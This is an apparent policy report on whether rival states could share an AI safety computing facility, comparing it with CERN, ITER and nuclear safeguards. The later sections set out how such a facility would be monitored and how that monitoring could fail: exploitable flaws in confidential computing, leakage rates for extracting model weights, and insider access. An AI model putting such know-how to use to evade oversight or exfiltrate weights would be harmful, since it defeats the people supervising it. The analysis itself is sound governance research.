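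China was never a partner. In 2007 a Chinese official said the country hoped to join, but the United States was unwilling. Since 2011 Congress has attached the Wolf Amendment, named after the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, to NASA's budget. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it. NASA can get an exception by certifying to Congress that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and includes no official directly involved in human rights abuses.

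The rule does not cover multilateral meetings. It applies only to NASA and the White House science office, so it would not by itself stop the Energy or Commerce Department from joining an AI facility with China. But Congress could easily add the same rule to those departments' budgets, and a president who wanted such a facility would have to prevent that every year.

China launched the first part of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed it the following year. Exclusion probably strengthened its reasons for building one, but in 1992 Beijing had already approved a plan leading to a space station. The United States now has less to offer China in orbit than it had in 2011.

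### Conditions and counterexamples

In every case that produced working cooperation, each side gained something it could not easily get alone. The Americans, for instance, wanted access to Soviet sites, and the Soviet scientists wanted recognition. Mutual benefit is not enough if export rules cover the equipment. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States then decided it could not supply the seismograph because of the technology controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

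The partners also kept secrets behind a physical boundary, such as a fence, a shielded cabinet or the wall of a module. Protecting secrets did not keep the plutonium agreement of 2000 in force. Each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, and neither had to hand over material in classified form. President Putin suspended the agreement on 3 October 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*. Washington had changed its disposal method, but Putin's conditions for resuming included fewer NATO forces in eastern Europe and compensation for sanctions.

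Most of these projects began when leaders on both sides wanted better relations, and the Trilateral Initiative faded when new leaders cared less. The space station, by contrast, has continued through years of open hostility because a breakup would be expensive for both sides. Few arms control arrangements would be that expensive to end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), a senior American official treated the expiry as a reason to move beyond older arms-control ideas.

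A narrow task also helped. The 1988 teams had to measure two explosions, and everyone could tell when they had finished. The Trilateral Initiative's task was narrow too, and it was nearly completed, but neither government had promised to use the result.

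## How does computing differ from colliders, fusion reactors and uranium?

AI computing differs from the three precedents mainly in what the machines can produce and who owns them. CERN's colliders produce measurements that governments are happy to publish, whereas AI chips can produce a model worth stealing. Companies own most of these chips, which fall behind newer ones within a few years. The precedents are therefore weak support for a shared laboratory that builds frontier models, and better support for a modest facility that publishes its findings. Such a facility might cost less than a thousandth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

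### The argument from precedent

The case that advocates make from CERN, ITER and the IAEA has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival states have pooled resources for costly science before.
2. AI safety research is costly science of the same kind.
3. Rival states can therefore pool resources for AI safety research.

ITER and the space station support the first premise, but CERN doesn't, because it never had two military rivals among its members. The second premise is weaker, and it depends on what "of the same kind" means. The relevant similarities are those that made cooperation attractive or safe, such as a cost that no member wanted to bear alone, or results with little military use. CERN and an AI data centre both use a great deal of electricity, but no state cooperated on CERN for that reason.

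Belfield wants a large joint AI project, but not one between the United States and China, which he calls "neither feasible nor desirable". He regards CERN, ITER and the space station as scientific projects without significant dual use. His preferred model is the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme with three tiers of allies, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. But Belfield is writing about a project to train the largest models, so his objection applies less to a laboratory that only studies published ones.

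### Feature by feature

| Feature | CERN's colliders | ITER | Uranium and plutonium | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low and indirect | Low | Very high once enriched or separated | High, on the same chips that do civilian work |
| Owner of the equipment | CERN | ITER Organization, with parts made by members | States and companies | Mostly companies |
| Could one state build it alone? | The largest economies could | The largest economies probably could | Several have | The United States and China can |
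| How easily can someone copy the product? | Easily, but CERN publishes it anyway | Results easily, workshop skills slowly | Nobody can copy the material | Model weights very easily |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Thousands of years for the material | A few years at the frontier |
| Visibility of misuse | Little to misuse | Little to misuse | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Buildings are visible, the work inside is not |
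| Expected profit | None from the collisions | 2030s at the earliest | Nuclear power already sells | AI services already sell |

Ownership matters because governments can pool only the equipment and know-how they have. When European states founded CERN, no company owned a better accelerator. In AI, companies hold the largest share of both. They keep it behind what *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an online essay on organising safety research, calls "a mounting wall of secrecy".

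The United States once tried to outbuild CERN by itself with the Superconducting Super Collider, a $5 billion machine. Frazier (2024) recounts the debate in Congress in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. Physicists from another field told Congress that the project would take money from their own, more immediately useful research. The House of Representatives voted to stop its funding in 1992, when CERN was working on a similar collider for nearly one-eighth of the price, and the government eventually dropped the project. Taxpayers' reluctance thus helped CERN become the place where American particle physicists went. AI companies don't face the same pressure to share, because they are building with private money.

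A collider also has to be complete and in one place to work, whereas computing can be divided among smaller data centres. Most safety experiments would run as well on ten national clusters of 1,000 chips as on one shared cluster of 10,000. Only the largest training runs need all the chips close together, so states would often have no technical need to share an AI machine.

Particle physicists mostly agreed that they needed higher energy next. Safety researchers have no equivalent shared goal. Frazier asks whether an international body would only evaluate models that companies submitted or would also develop ways to reduce the risks. He expects that each addition to its mission could make members less willing to take part. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* raises the opposite worry, that a goal set by governments or companies would narrow the field too early. Rivals would probably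 have to accept one anyway, because compliance with a narrow goal is easier to check.

AI computing also changes faster than colliders or fusion reactors. The Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, and CERN's members aim to be able to decide on its successor by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). European auditors report that the planned end of ITER has moved from 2042 to 2059 (Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*). Belfield thinks a generation of AI chips goes out of date within years or even months. ITER's members argued over a site for 18 months. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would become eight times as big in that time.

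### What a safety facility would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their forecasts totalled $720–740 billion by the end of October. Most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

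CERN's member states are due to pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026 and its associate members another 44 million, according to CERN. Together that is about $1.6 billion if a franc is worth $1.25. ITER has no official total cost, and the estimates given earlier range from $32 billion to $71 billion.

At their planned rate, the four companies would spend CERN's yearly budget in about 19 hours and ITER's total cost in 16 to 36 days. These comparisons can easily mislead, because CERN's budget also pays for staff and electricity, and ITER's total covers decades of work. The companies are also building enough capacity to serve customers worldwide, which a safety facility would not need to do.

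A fairer approach is to start from what the facility would need. Suppose each chip costs $50,000 once installed, including its share of the building and network. The EU's plans for AI gigafactories imply a price of about that size. The 10,000-chip machine described earlier would then cost:

10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million

The table compares this with other projects. The figure for NAIRR, the American public computing resource, is the budget a congressional task force proposed, as Frazier reports.

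| Project | Approximate cost | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Test bed of 500 chips for verification methods | $25 million | 0.003% |
| Safety facility of 10,000 chips | $500 million | 0.07% |
| CERN, contributions for 2026 | $1.6 billion | 0.2% |
| NAIRR, as proposed | $2.6 billion | 0.4% |
| One leading cluster in 2028, as projected | $20.6 billion | 3% |
| ITER, all years | $32–71 billion | 4–10% |

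The chips would need replacing regularly. Replacing a quarter of the machine's 10,000 chips each year would cost about $125 million, or 8 per cent of CERN's budget, not counting electricity and salaries. Several mid-sized countries could afford that without a partner.

The low cost of a 10,000-chip facility makes CERN and ITER weaker precedents for sharing one. European governments founded CERN largely because none of them wanted to pay for a leading accelerator alone. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* attributes the American withdrawal from ITER in 1998 to the project's price, and the remaining partners then redesigned the machine to halve the cost. For the United States and China, getting results that both trust is a better reason to share a facility than splitting its cost.

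Cost may still become a reason to pool frontier work. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon invested $45.2 billion more than their businesses generated in cash, according to Finance.ua. So far the companies have mostly covered such gaps with money from investors. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If investors became less willing to fund them, the companies might look for partners, though they would presumably approach the US government and its allies before China.

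### Chips and fissile material

The strongest argument for an "IAEA for AI" is the comparison between chips and uranium. Belfield likens training a model to enriching uranium, because each process turns a scarce input into something potentially dangerous, at a site that is hard to hide. A leading data centre in 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them could leave nearly all of the electronics industry unaffected.

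Few companies can make these chips, which makes the chips easier to count. But Belfield points out that the companies at the supply chain's bottlenecks are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Washington and Moscow could support the same nuclear controls because both exported nuclear technology and both wanted to keep bombs away from other countries. With chips, the United States and its partners control the supply and China is the main target of the controls, so China has less reason to help run such a system and a strong reason to build its own chips.

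Inspectors can also measure how far uranium is enriched, which separates power-station fuel from weapons material. They can't classify chips this way, because the same chip can test a model for dangerous abilities and train a military model later that day without looking any different.

People can also use a chip without possessing it, whereas a state that wants plutonium for a bomb has to obtain the plutonium. American export controls do not stop Chinese firms from using the most advanced chips over a network, according to LaC News24. Every chip at a joint facility could therefore be in place while a user on another continent did forbidden work on them.

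Chips are easier to control than fissile material in one respect, because hidden chips lose much of their value within years, while plutonium that a state hid in 1990 would still work in a bomb today. Belfield sees this as an advantage for his Secure Chips Agreement, since a country that broke the rules could not rely on its stockpile for long before it needed new deliveries. But the weights of models already trained on those chips would remain usable, and the country could copy them without limit.

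Better algorithms work against the inspectors. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but AI researchers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 3 × 10^24 in five years:

10^26 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 10,000-chip facility would need about 289 days for the first run and nine days for the second. If inspectors had approved the machine because it was too slow to be dangerous, they would have to keep revising their limit, or the members would have to agree to shrink the machine. Belfield adds that chip controls encourage this kind of progress, because a country short of chips gains more from using them efficiently.

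### Can a facility work around the differences?

Safety findings can be public even when models are secret. Frazier argues that research into AI's less obvious risks has little commercial value, so companies do too little of it. They would also lose little if somebody else did the research and published it. Publishing the findings addresses the problem of copying, since nobody needs to steal a published paper, but the case for it is less convincing for the biological tests and dual-use methods described earlier. A rival with more chips can also do more with the same published findings.

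Frazier doubts that a "CERN for AI" would work. He prefers to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has experts review published research but does none of its own. Its 195 member governments settle its budget and procedures by consensus. The international AI safety report works in roughly this way. The IPCC model avoids the dangers of a shared machine, but it cannot supply new experiments.

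A safety facility can also stay well behind the frontier. Chips too old to train a leading model can still repeat last year's experiment as quickly as before, so ageing matters much less. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes independent researchers as largely limited to models on the scale of GPT-2, from 2019. That seems too strong, since many of them download and study much larger models, but it is more plausible for those who train their own. Belfield puts GPT-2's training at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which the 10,000-chip facility could perform in about eight minutes. Researchers could do a lot with such a machine if they did not assume their results would hold for the largest systems.

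Private ownership looks like a problem that contracts could solve. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for several governments, and a facility could similarly rent chips from a cloud company or pay a developer for supervised access to a model. Companies have not been eager so far. EuroHPC, which buys Europe's shared supercomputers, hoped to raise €900 million from private partners in 2021–27 but had received only 0.3 per cent of that by the end of 2024, according to Science|Business. Auditors blame this sort of shortfall partly on a slow start, so the final figure may be higher.

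A company's contract also cannot override its government's restrictions. Frazier notes that US law bars even nationals of Japan, an ally, from sensitive government-sponsored research. A Chinese researcher would face at least as many restrictions.

### Which parts of the institutions carry over?

CERN's duty to publish should work for most safety research if members agree in advance which topics to leave out. Contributions scaled to national income should also work. Under this system, Germany pays CERN about 120 times as much as Estonia. The system can also cope with emergencies. When Ukraine could not pay the second part of its 2022 contribution, the CERN Council waived it and divided the missing 500,000 francs among the member states in proportion to their shares.

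Payment in kind needs only a small adjustment to work for computing. ITER's members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as goods and services, according to ITER. The project values these contributions in its own currency, the ITER Unit of Account, so that a member gets the same credit for a part whatever it costs to make at home. AI chips lose value so quickly that a computing facility would do better to credit members for the computing hours they supply each year. A member would then have to replace its old chips to keep contributing its share.

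Several other arrangements would need bigger changes. Frazier favours equal votes because they protect researchers from governments' shifting priorities. The country that supplied most of the chips might accept equal votes on the research programme if every owner kept a veto over its own models. ITER's distinction between what members bring and what they invent together would help, provided the members also settled who owns the results of tests on a borrowed model.

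CERN could ban military work without inspectors, but an AI facility would have to enforce the same ban by checking what its users run. The IAEA's accounting methods would help only partly. Inspectors could count chips as they count fuel rods, but the count would not reveal forbidden work, because the chips are all still there after the computing time has been used.

Some features of CERN would not carry over to AI. After CERN opened, several members mothballed their national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva. Frazier thinks this is unlikely in AI, where governments treat leadership as a matter of security and prosperity. Admitting thousands of visiting scientists, as CERN does, would also be reckless in a building that held a member's unpublished model weights.

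The mutual dependence among ITER's members would also be hard to reproduce. In a facility built around American-designed chips, China would probably supply few parts that the other members could not quickly replace, so the project could survive a Chinese departure much more easily than an American one.

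## How could rivals check a shared computing facility without exposing their secrets?

Rivals could check most of what happens in a shared facility by sealing each job in encrypted memory, recording what enters and leaves the building, and re-running a random sample of the work. Engineers have tried several of these methods separately, but a complete system that could withstand a hostile government has only been proposed. The hardest part to trust is the AI chip, because nobody can fully inspect one without destroying it. Even perfect monitoring of the facility would not show what its members did in their own data centres.

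### What members would need to confirm

A government that lent models or staff to a joint facility would want to know that:

- the chips are the ones the members declared
- the chips run only work that the members have agreed on
- model weights and data stay inside
- the host state cannot spy on visitors' work or gain much by seizing the machine
- no member has planted faults in the equipment or software

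Members of a shared computing facility have to see some of the work to confirm that it is what they agreed on, but the owner of a model wants nobody else to see it. Information barriers solved a similar problem for plutonium from warheads by showing inspectors only "pass" or "fail". A computing facility would need something similar for code, models and test questions, and it would have to work continuously.

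*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that declared work ran as described, that models and data have the properties their owners claim, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Checking a joint facility requires only the first three tasks, at a single site.

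*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates agreements to pool resources as already verifiable, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses what they contribute. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for all data centres only after several years of serious effort. Their rating for pooled resources covers misuse of the shared machine but not how researchers use what they have learned once they are home, and they expect such use to remain the main limit on agreements to share knowledge.

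### Secret programmes elsewhere

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the computing power needed to violate an AI treaty falls, finding hidden sites becomes impossible before the other policing tasks do. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A member's secret copy of the 10,000-chip machine described earlier would therefore be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

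Sales records can partly show who owns the world's leading AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

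A treaty that tried to close this gap would have to be very intrusive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans concentrations of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Even the 500-chip test bed is about 30 times that size. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

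A joint facility can open without any of this if its members' promises cover only their conduct on the shared site. A member with a secret programme would probably have it even without the facility. But a government that presented a clean record there as proof of restraint at home would mislead its public.

### One job, from proposal to result

Chinese researchers might want to test an American company's unpublished model with questions that they also want to keep secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for such a test, but rivals would need to extend it.

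The researchers would first submit a proposal that states the purpose of the test, the chips and hours it needs, and the form of the result. A committee with equal numbers of members from each side, like the one at Serpukhov, would check the proposal against a list of permitted topics. The committee would learn the research question and the approximate size of the job.

Each side then reads the code the other wants to run, and nothing runs until both approve. The code's owner can black out passages that contain trade secrets, and a program confirms that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Each side can also give the other a dummy model or dummy questions to use while preparing the test. Reviewers see how the code is organised, but not the weights or the real questions.

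The operator next starts a sealed environment using confidential computing, a feature of some processors that keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor produces a signed report containing a fingerprint of the software. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from data that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. Engineers on each side compare the reported fingerprint with the one they get by building the software from its published source code. If the two match, the engineers know exactly which software is running, without learning anything about the model.

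If the fingerprints match, the company uploads its weights and the researchers upload their questions through encrypted connections. While the job runs, inspectors from both sides watch the room, the power supply and the cables. They learn when the job ran, how much electricity it used and how much data crossed the boundary.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that devices on those cables record fingerprints of all the data that passes. Both sides receive the fingerprints, but each keeps its own data. Inspectors can later pick part of the job at random and require the owners to send the data for that part to a separate sealed cluster. The cluster checks the data against the fingerprints and repeats the calculation, and the inspectors learn only whether everything matches.

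Finally, staff from both sides check that the result has the agreed form and release it to the intended recipients. An overall score reveals little about the questions, unlike a full transcript, which would reveal most of them. When the environment closes, the processor destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory. The committee would also have to limit repeat tests, as with the biological tests described earlier.

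Trask and colleagues tried the central steps on a single H100 chip with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose weights are secret. One test used private questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, and another used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. They believe this was the first time the technology had protected one organisation's secret model and another's secret questions at once. Encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review were the main cause of delay, and they would take even longer between governments that distrust each other.

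The pilot fell well short of what rivals would need. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the report on the software, so the testers had to trust Google at every stage. Some of its code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that outsiders could check. AVERI, the American non-profit that ran the MLCommons test, knowingly accepted these limits, but a Chinese institute probably would not. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many chips as the next step, so their results do not yet apply to a large training experiment.

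### How ready are the methods?

| Method | What it can confirm | State in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number and type of chips | Usable now |
| Human inspection | Cabling, access to rooms, conduct of staff | Usable now, with a long record in arms control |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing took place | Meters are standard, but error rates are unknown |
| Network monitoring | What entered and left | Components in use, complete device untested |
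| Re-running samples | That a declared job really ran | Works under fixed conditions, needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Confidential computing | Which software ran, without showing the data | On sale, but doubtful against a determined state |
| Tamper-evident hardware | That nobody has opened an enclosure | Suitable server enclosures still in development |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | No working prototype |

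*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least mature. Checking a single joint facility relies on some of the more mature ones, which is an advantage over checking a whole country.

Chip inventories matter most at a small facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests no further monitoring for sites with too few chips for a large training run, but warns that developers may learn to combine small clusters for one run. The 500-chip test bed is slow enough to be harmless only if nobody can link it to other machines, so inspectors would have to check its connections as carefully as they count its chips.

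Power meters give inspectors a useful but rough estimate of how much computing a facility is doing. At about one kilowatt per chip, the 10,000-chip machine would draw 10 megawatts. If inspectors could estimate computing from electricity only to within 5 per cent, they could miss 500 chips' worth of extra work. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to deceive it. It would also help less at a joint facility than elsewhere, because most of the permitted work there would be AI research. Inspectors would need to know which model a user was training, and the software detects only whether training is taking place.

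On-chip metering would count a chip's operations directly. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against deliberate cheating. One alternative is a "hardware-enabled guarantee", which puts a second processor and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor monitors all instructions and data reaching the chip and applies the agreed rules. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely. A new joint facility could skip most of the second period by buying the first suitable chips.

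Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some in as little as several months, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Both forecasts come from people who want the work to go ahead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026, and working prototypes would follow.

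Confidential computing is already commercially available, but AI companies rarely offer it to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document it for their models, and that Google offers it on its cloud machines but not through its main model service. Confidential computing also leaves two of the members' needs unmet. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that it does not by itself restrict what software sends over a network, and that it does not guarantee the machine will keep running.

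Baker and colleagues propose combining three technical methods with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, each of which should provide some assurance even if the others fail. They expect that a capable state could get round the technical methods until engineers have developed and tested them much more. Harack and colleagues sound more hopeful. The two reports are not entirely independent, because Brundage helped to write both, as well as the paper on the Google pilot.

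### How many samples are enough?

Re-running every job would double the cost of the facility, so inspectors would re-run only a sample. Sampling goes back to a 2023 scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, whom Koopmanschap and Barten also credit with the idea of re-running declared work. In one part of the scheme, as Belfield describes it, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running undeclared training, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

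Suppose inspectors draw random chip-hours, meaning one chip's work for one hour, and check each against the log. The chance that they catch at least one misuse is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share misused × share of sampled misuse recognised)^number of samples

If a member misuses 5 per cent of the chip-hours and inspectors recognise every misused hour they sample, 59 samples give a 95 per cent chance of detection:

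1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If inspectors recognise only half of the misused hours they sample, they need to sample 119 hours. If the member misuses only 0.5 per cent of its hours and the inspectors recognise every case, they need to sample 598. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, where one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 samples give a 96 per cent chance of detecting false records.

The calculation assumes that the log covers every hour of every chip, that inspectors choose their samples independently, and that nobody can predict the choice or alter the evidence afterwards. It also assumes that each hour is either entirely honest or entirely misused, and that honest work never looks like misuse. The assumption about the log is the hardest to meet, and if a member could run work that left no record, taking more samples would not reveal it.

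False alarms could also be a serious problem. Large calculations sometimes give slightly different results when repeated, because computers round numbers in a different order. If this made 1 per cent of honest samples look suspicious, 598 samples would produce about six false alarms. Developers can already make models repeat their answers exactly if they keep the hardware, software and grouping of requests the same. The facility could require this, though it would lose some flexibility.

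A larger machine does not require more samples, but a member could do more harm with the same share of it. Five per cent of the 10,000-chip machine's time over a year is 4.4 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a third of what it took to train GPT-4. The same share of the 500-chip test bed's time would provide a twentieth as much computation.

A complete GPT-4-sized run would be easier to catch. It would take up 16 per cent of the larger machine's year, so 18 samples would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But if inspectors waited until December to draw their samples, they might find a run that had finished in March, and the model could have been moved by then, so they would need to sample every week or so.

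The computing time needed for sampling looks manageable. An hour's work on one chip may be part of a job running on 1,000 chips, and inspectors might have to repeat that hour on all of them. At that rate, 598 samples would take about 598,000 chip-hours, or 0.7 per cent of the larger machine's annual capacity.

### Foreign chips, hidden flaws and insiders

Nvidia designs most of the chips that a joint facility would want, so Chinese members would have to trust American hardware that they could not properly inspect. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. It is also impossible to prove that two chips are identical. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews protections from design through to manufacture and finds that none is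 sufficient alone.

The members could buy spare chips and let each side choose some to take apart. This works against a fault that must be in many chips to do harm. But if one chip in 10,000 were faulty, an inspector who destroyed 100 would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and that one chip might be enough to expose other members' data.

A more promising answer is to build a system that neither side has to trust. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, simple optical parts split the light in the outgoing cables so that each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check that the recording devices work correctly. Where the equipment needs random numbers, each side supplies part of every number so that neither controls it. Harack and colleagues add that such devices can use older, simpler chips, which inspectors can examine or the members can make together. The members could then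 use AI chips they don't trust, provided that nothing could leave the building unrecorded.

Some information would still get out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips serving outside customers at full capacity could, in the worst case, leak 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, extracting that model from a 500-chip test bed would take about two and a half years. A research facility that released only short results would leak far less. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their device, and it would protect nothing if the building had another communication link to the outside.

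Undisclosed flaws are harder to guard against. Intelligence agencies look for weaknesses in widely used software and have good reason to keep them secret. Harack and colleagues say that a capable state might find and exploit such a flaw in confidential computing, and that Nvidia did not design the version on its H100 generation to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The members could run two independent methods side by side, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the other. But this would not reveal a weakness that only one government knew about, so it would be sensible to keep the most valuable models out until the system has withstood years of attack.

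Ansari argues that members should aim to detect tampering, as the IAEA does with its seals, rather than demand hardware that nobody can tamper with. This standard is realistic for chips and cameras but less reassuring for model weights, because an owner who finds a broken seal cannot undo any copying that has already happened.

Insiders pose a similar difficulty, since operators and inspectors need enough access to do their jobs. Sealed memory limits what any one of them can see, and the facility could require staff from two countries for every sensitive task. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that how well they work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. A Chinese or American engineer who reported their own government would also have reason to fear returning home.

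### One neutral site, two sites or remote access

Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, where neither can read the other's data. It would mainly be used to check evidence from national data centres, but the same building could host joint research. A neutral host would have less reason than Washington or Beijing to copy visitors' models, though either government might put pressure on it. The site should also be well away from military bases and other secret facilities, so that inspectors don't raise suspicions unrelated to AI.

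The host country could seize the facility wherever it was built. If the encryption keys were erased when the power went off, the models would stay protected, but the host would still have the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips with thousands of small security circuits, each of which checks for a valid licence. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. If every member had to approve each licence renewal, a seized machine would soon stop working. But any member could also stop the facility during an unrelated quarrel by refusing renewal, and the chips do not exist yet.

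Paired sites would put one machine in each country, with the other country's inspectors present at both. Researchers could run the same experiment at each site and compare the results, so a planted fault would have to affect both machines in the same way to go unnoticed. A government that seized the machine on its territory could expect to lose the one abroad. This resembles the experiments of 1988, when each country hosted one explosion. The arrangement suits published models, but an American company would be very reluctant to send secret weights to a site in China, however good the encryption.

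Rivals could also place their own machines side by side at a joint facility, each in a room its owner guards, so that no shared processor would need to hold both sides' secrets. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar setup, in which organisations analyse their combined data without revealing their own data to each other. Each organisation keeps its own machine, and a fast local network connects them. Software redesigned for such a network ran up to ten times as fast as existing software on the same network.

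Remote access is the cheapest option. One state or company owns the machine, and researchers elsewhere send jobs to it. They can check the machine's signed report on its software without knowing where the machine is. But they cannot watch the building, so they must trust the chipmaker and the owner not to collude against them. This is probably acceptable for experiments on published models, where the researchers risk little more than a false result and can repeat the work at home.

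Paired test beds seem the best choice for a first trial of verification methods, because each government could practise as both host and inspector. Two 500-chip machines would cost about $50 million at the price assumed earlier.

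## Why have rival governments not joined such a facility?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a place in a shared computing facility, so neither has had to refuse one. Their reasons have to be inferred from what their leaders say about sharing AI and what the two governments do about chips. American officials think the United States is ahead and that sharing AI would help China catch up. China is trying to stop depending on American chips and prefers international bodies that it helped to design. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, which they can do without a shared facility.

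### When a gain is not enough

In 1988 the American political scientist Joseph Grieco offered a formula for why a government might refuse a deal that would benefit it:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value of the deal to a state, V is what the state gains, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two gains. A state with a k of zero considers only its own gain. The value of k should be small between allies and large between military rivals.

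Suppose a joint facility is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China, because extra computing power matters more to the side with fewer chips. If k is 1, the result for the United States is:

U = 2 − 1 × (5 − 2) = −1

The United States would gain from the facility but still stay out, because it would join only if k were below two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but they show why a leader can reasonably refuse to join a useful facility.

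Safety research can change the result by making both countries safer. If it reduces a common risk by an amount worth r to each, both gains rise equally and the gap stays at 3:

U = (2 + r) − 1 × 3 = r − 1

Joining then pays if r is more than 1. If k is 2, r has to be more than 4.

The risk therefore has to threaten both countries about equally. Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) think misuse by non-state actors is perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation, and suggest starting with cyberattacks and biology. In another text, Tsinghua CISS points out that neither country benefits if small groups gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named much the same dangers in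 September 2026, along with AI agents that nobody can control.

The research also must not help the rival much in other ways. If a safety method makes Chinese models more reliable, and that reliability is worth another 2 to China, the gap grows to 5 and r has to exceed 3. The verification methods and agreed protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rated as low-risk would meet this condition most easily.

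Third, publishing the results weakens the leader's reason to join. If other countries ran the facility and published everything, the United States would get the same reduction in risk without joining, and joining would again be worth −1 to it. The leader has a better reason to join when the work cannot succeed without its participation, as with a verification method that both sides have to trust.

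Nobody knows the size of k, and a longer lead may not reduce it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely. None of them had a clear answer, and she concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If she is right, waiting until the United States feels secure enough to share would be a mistake.

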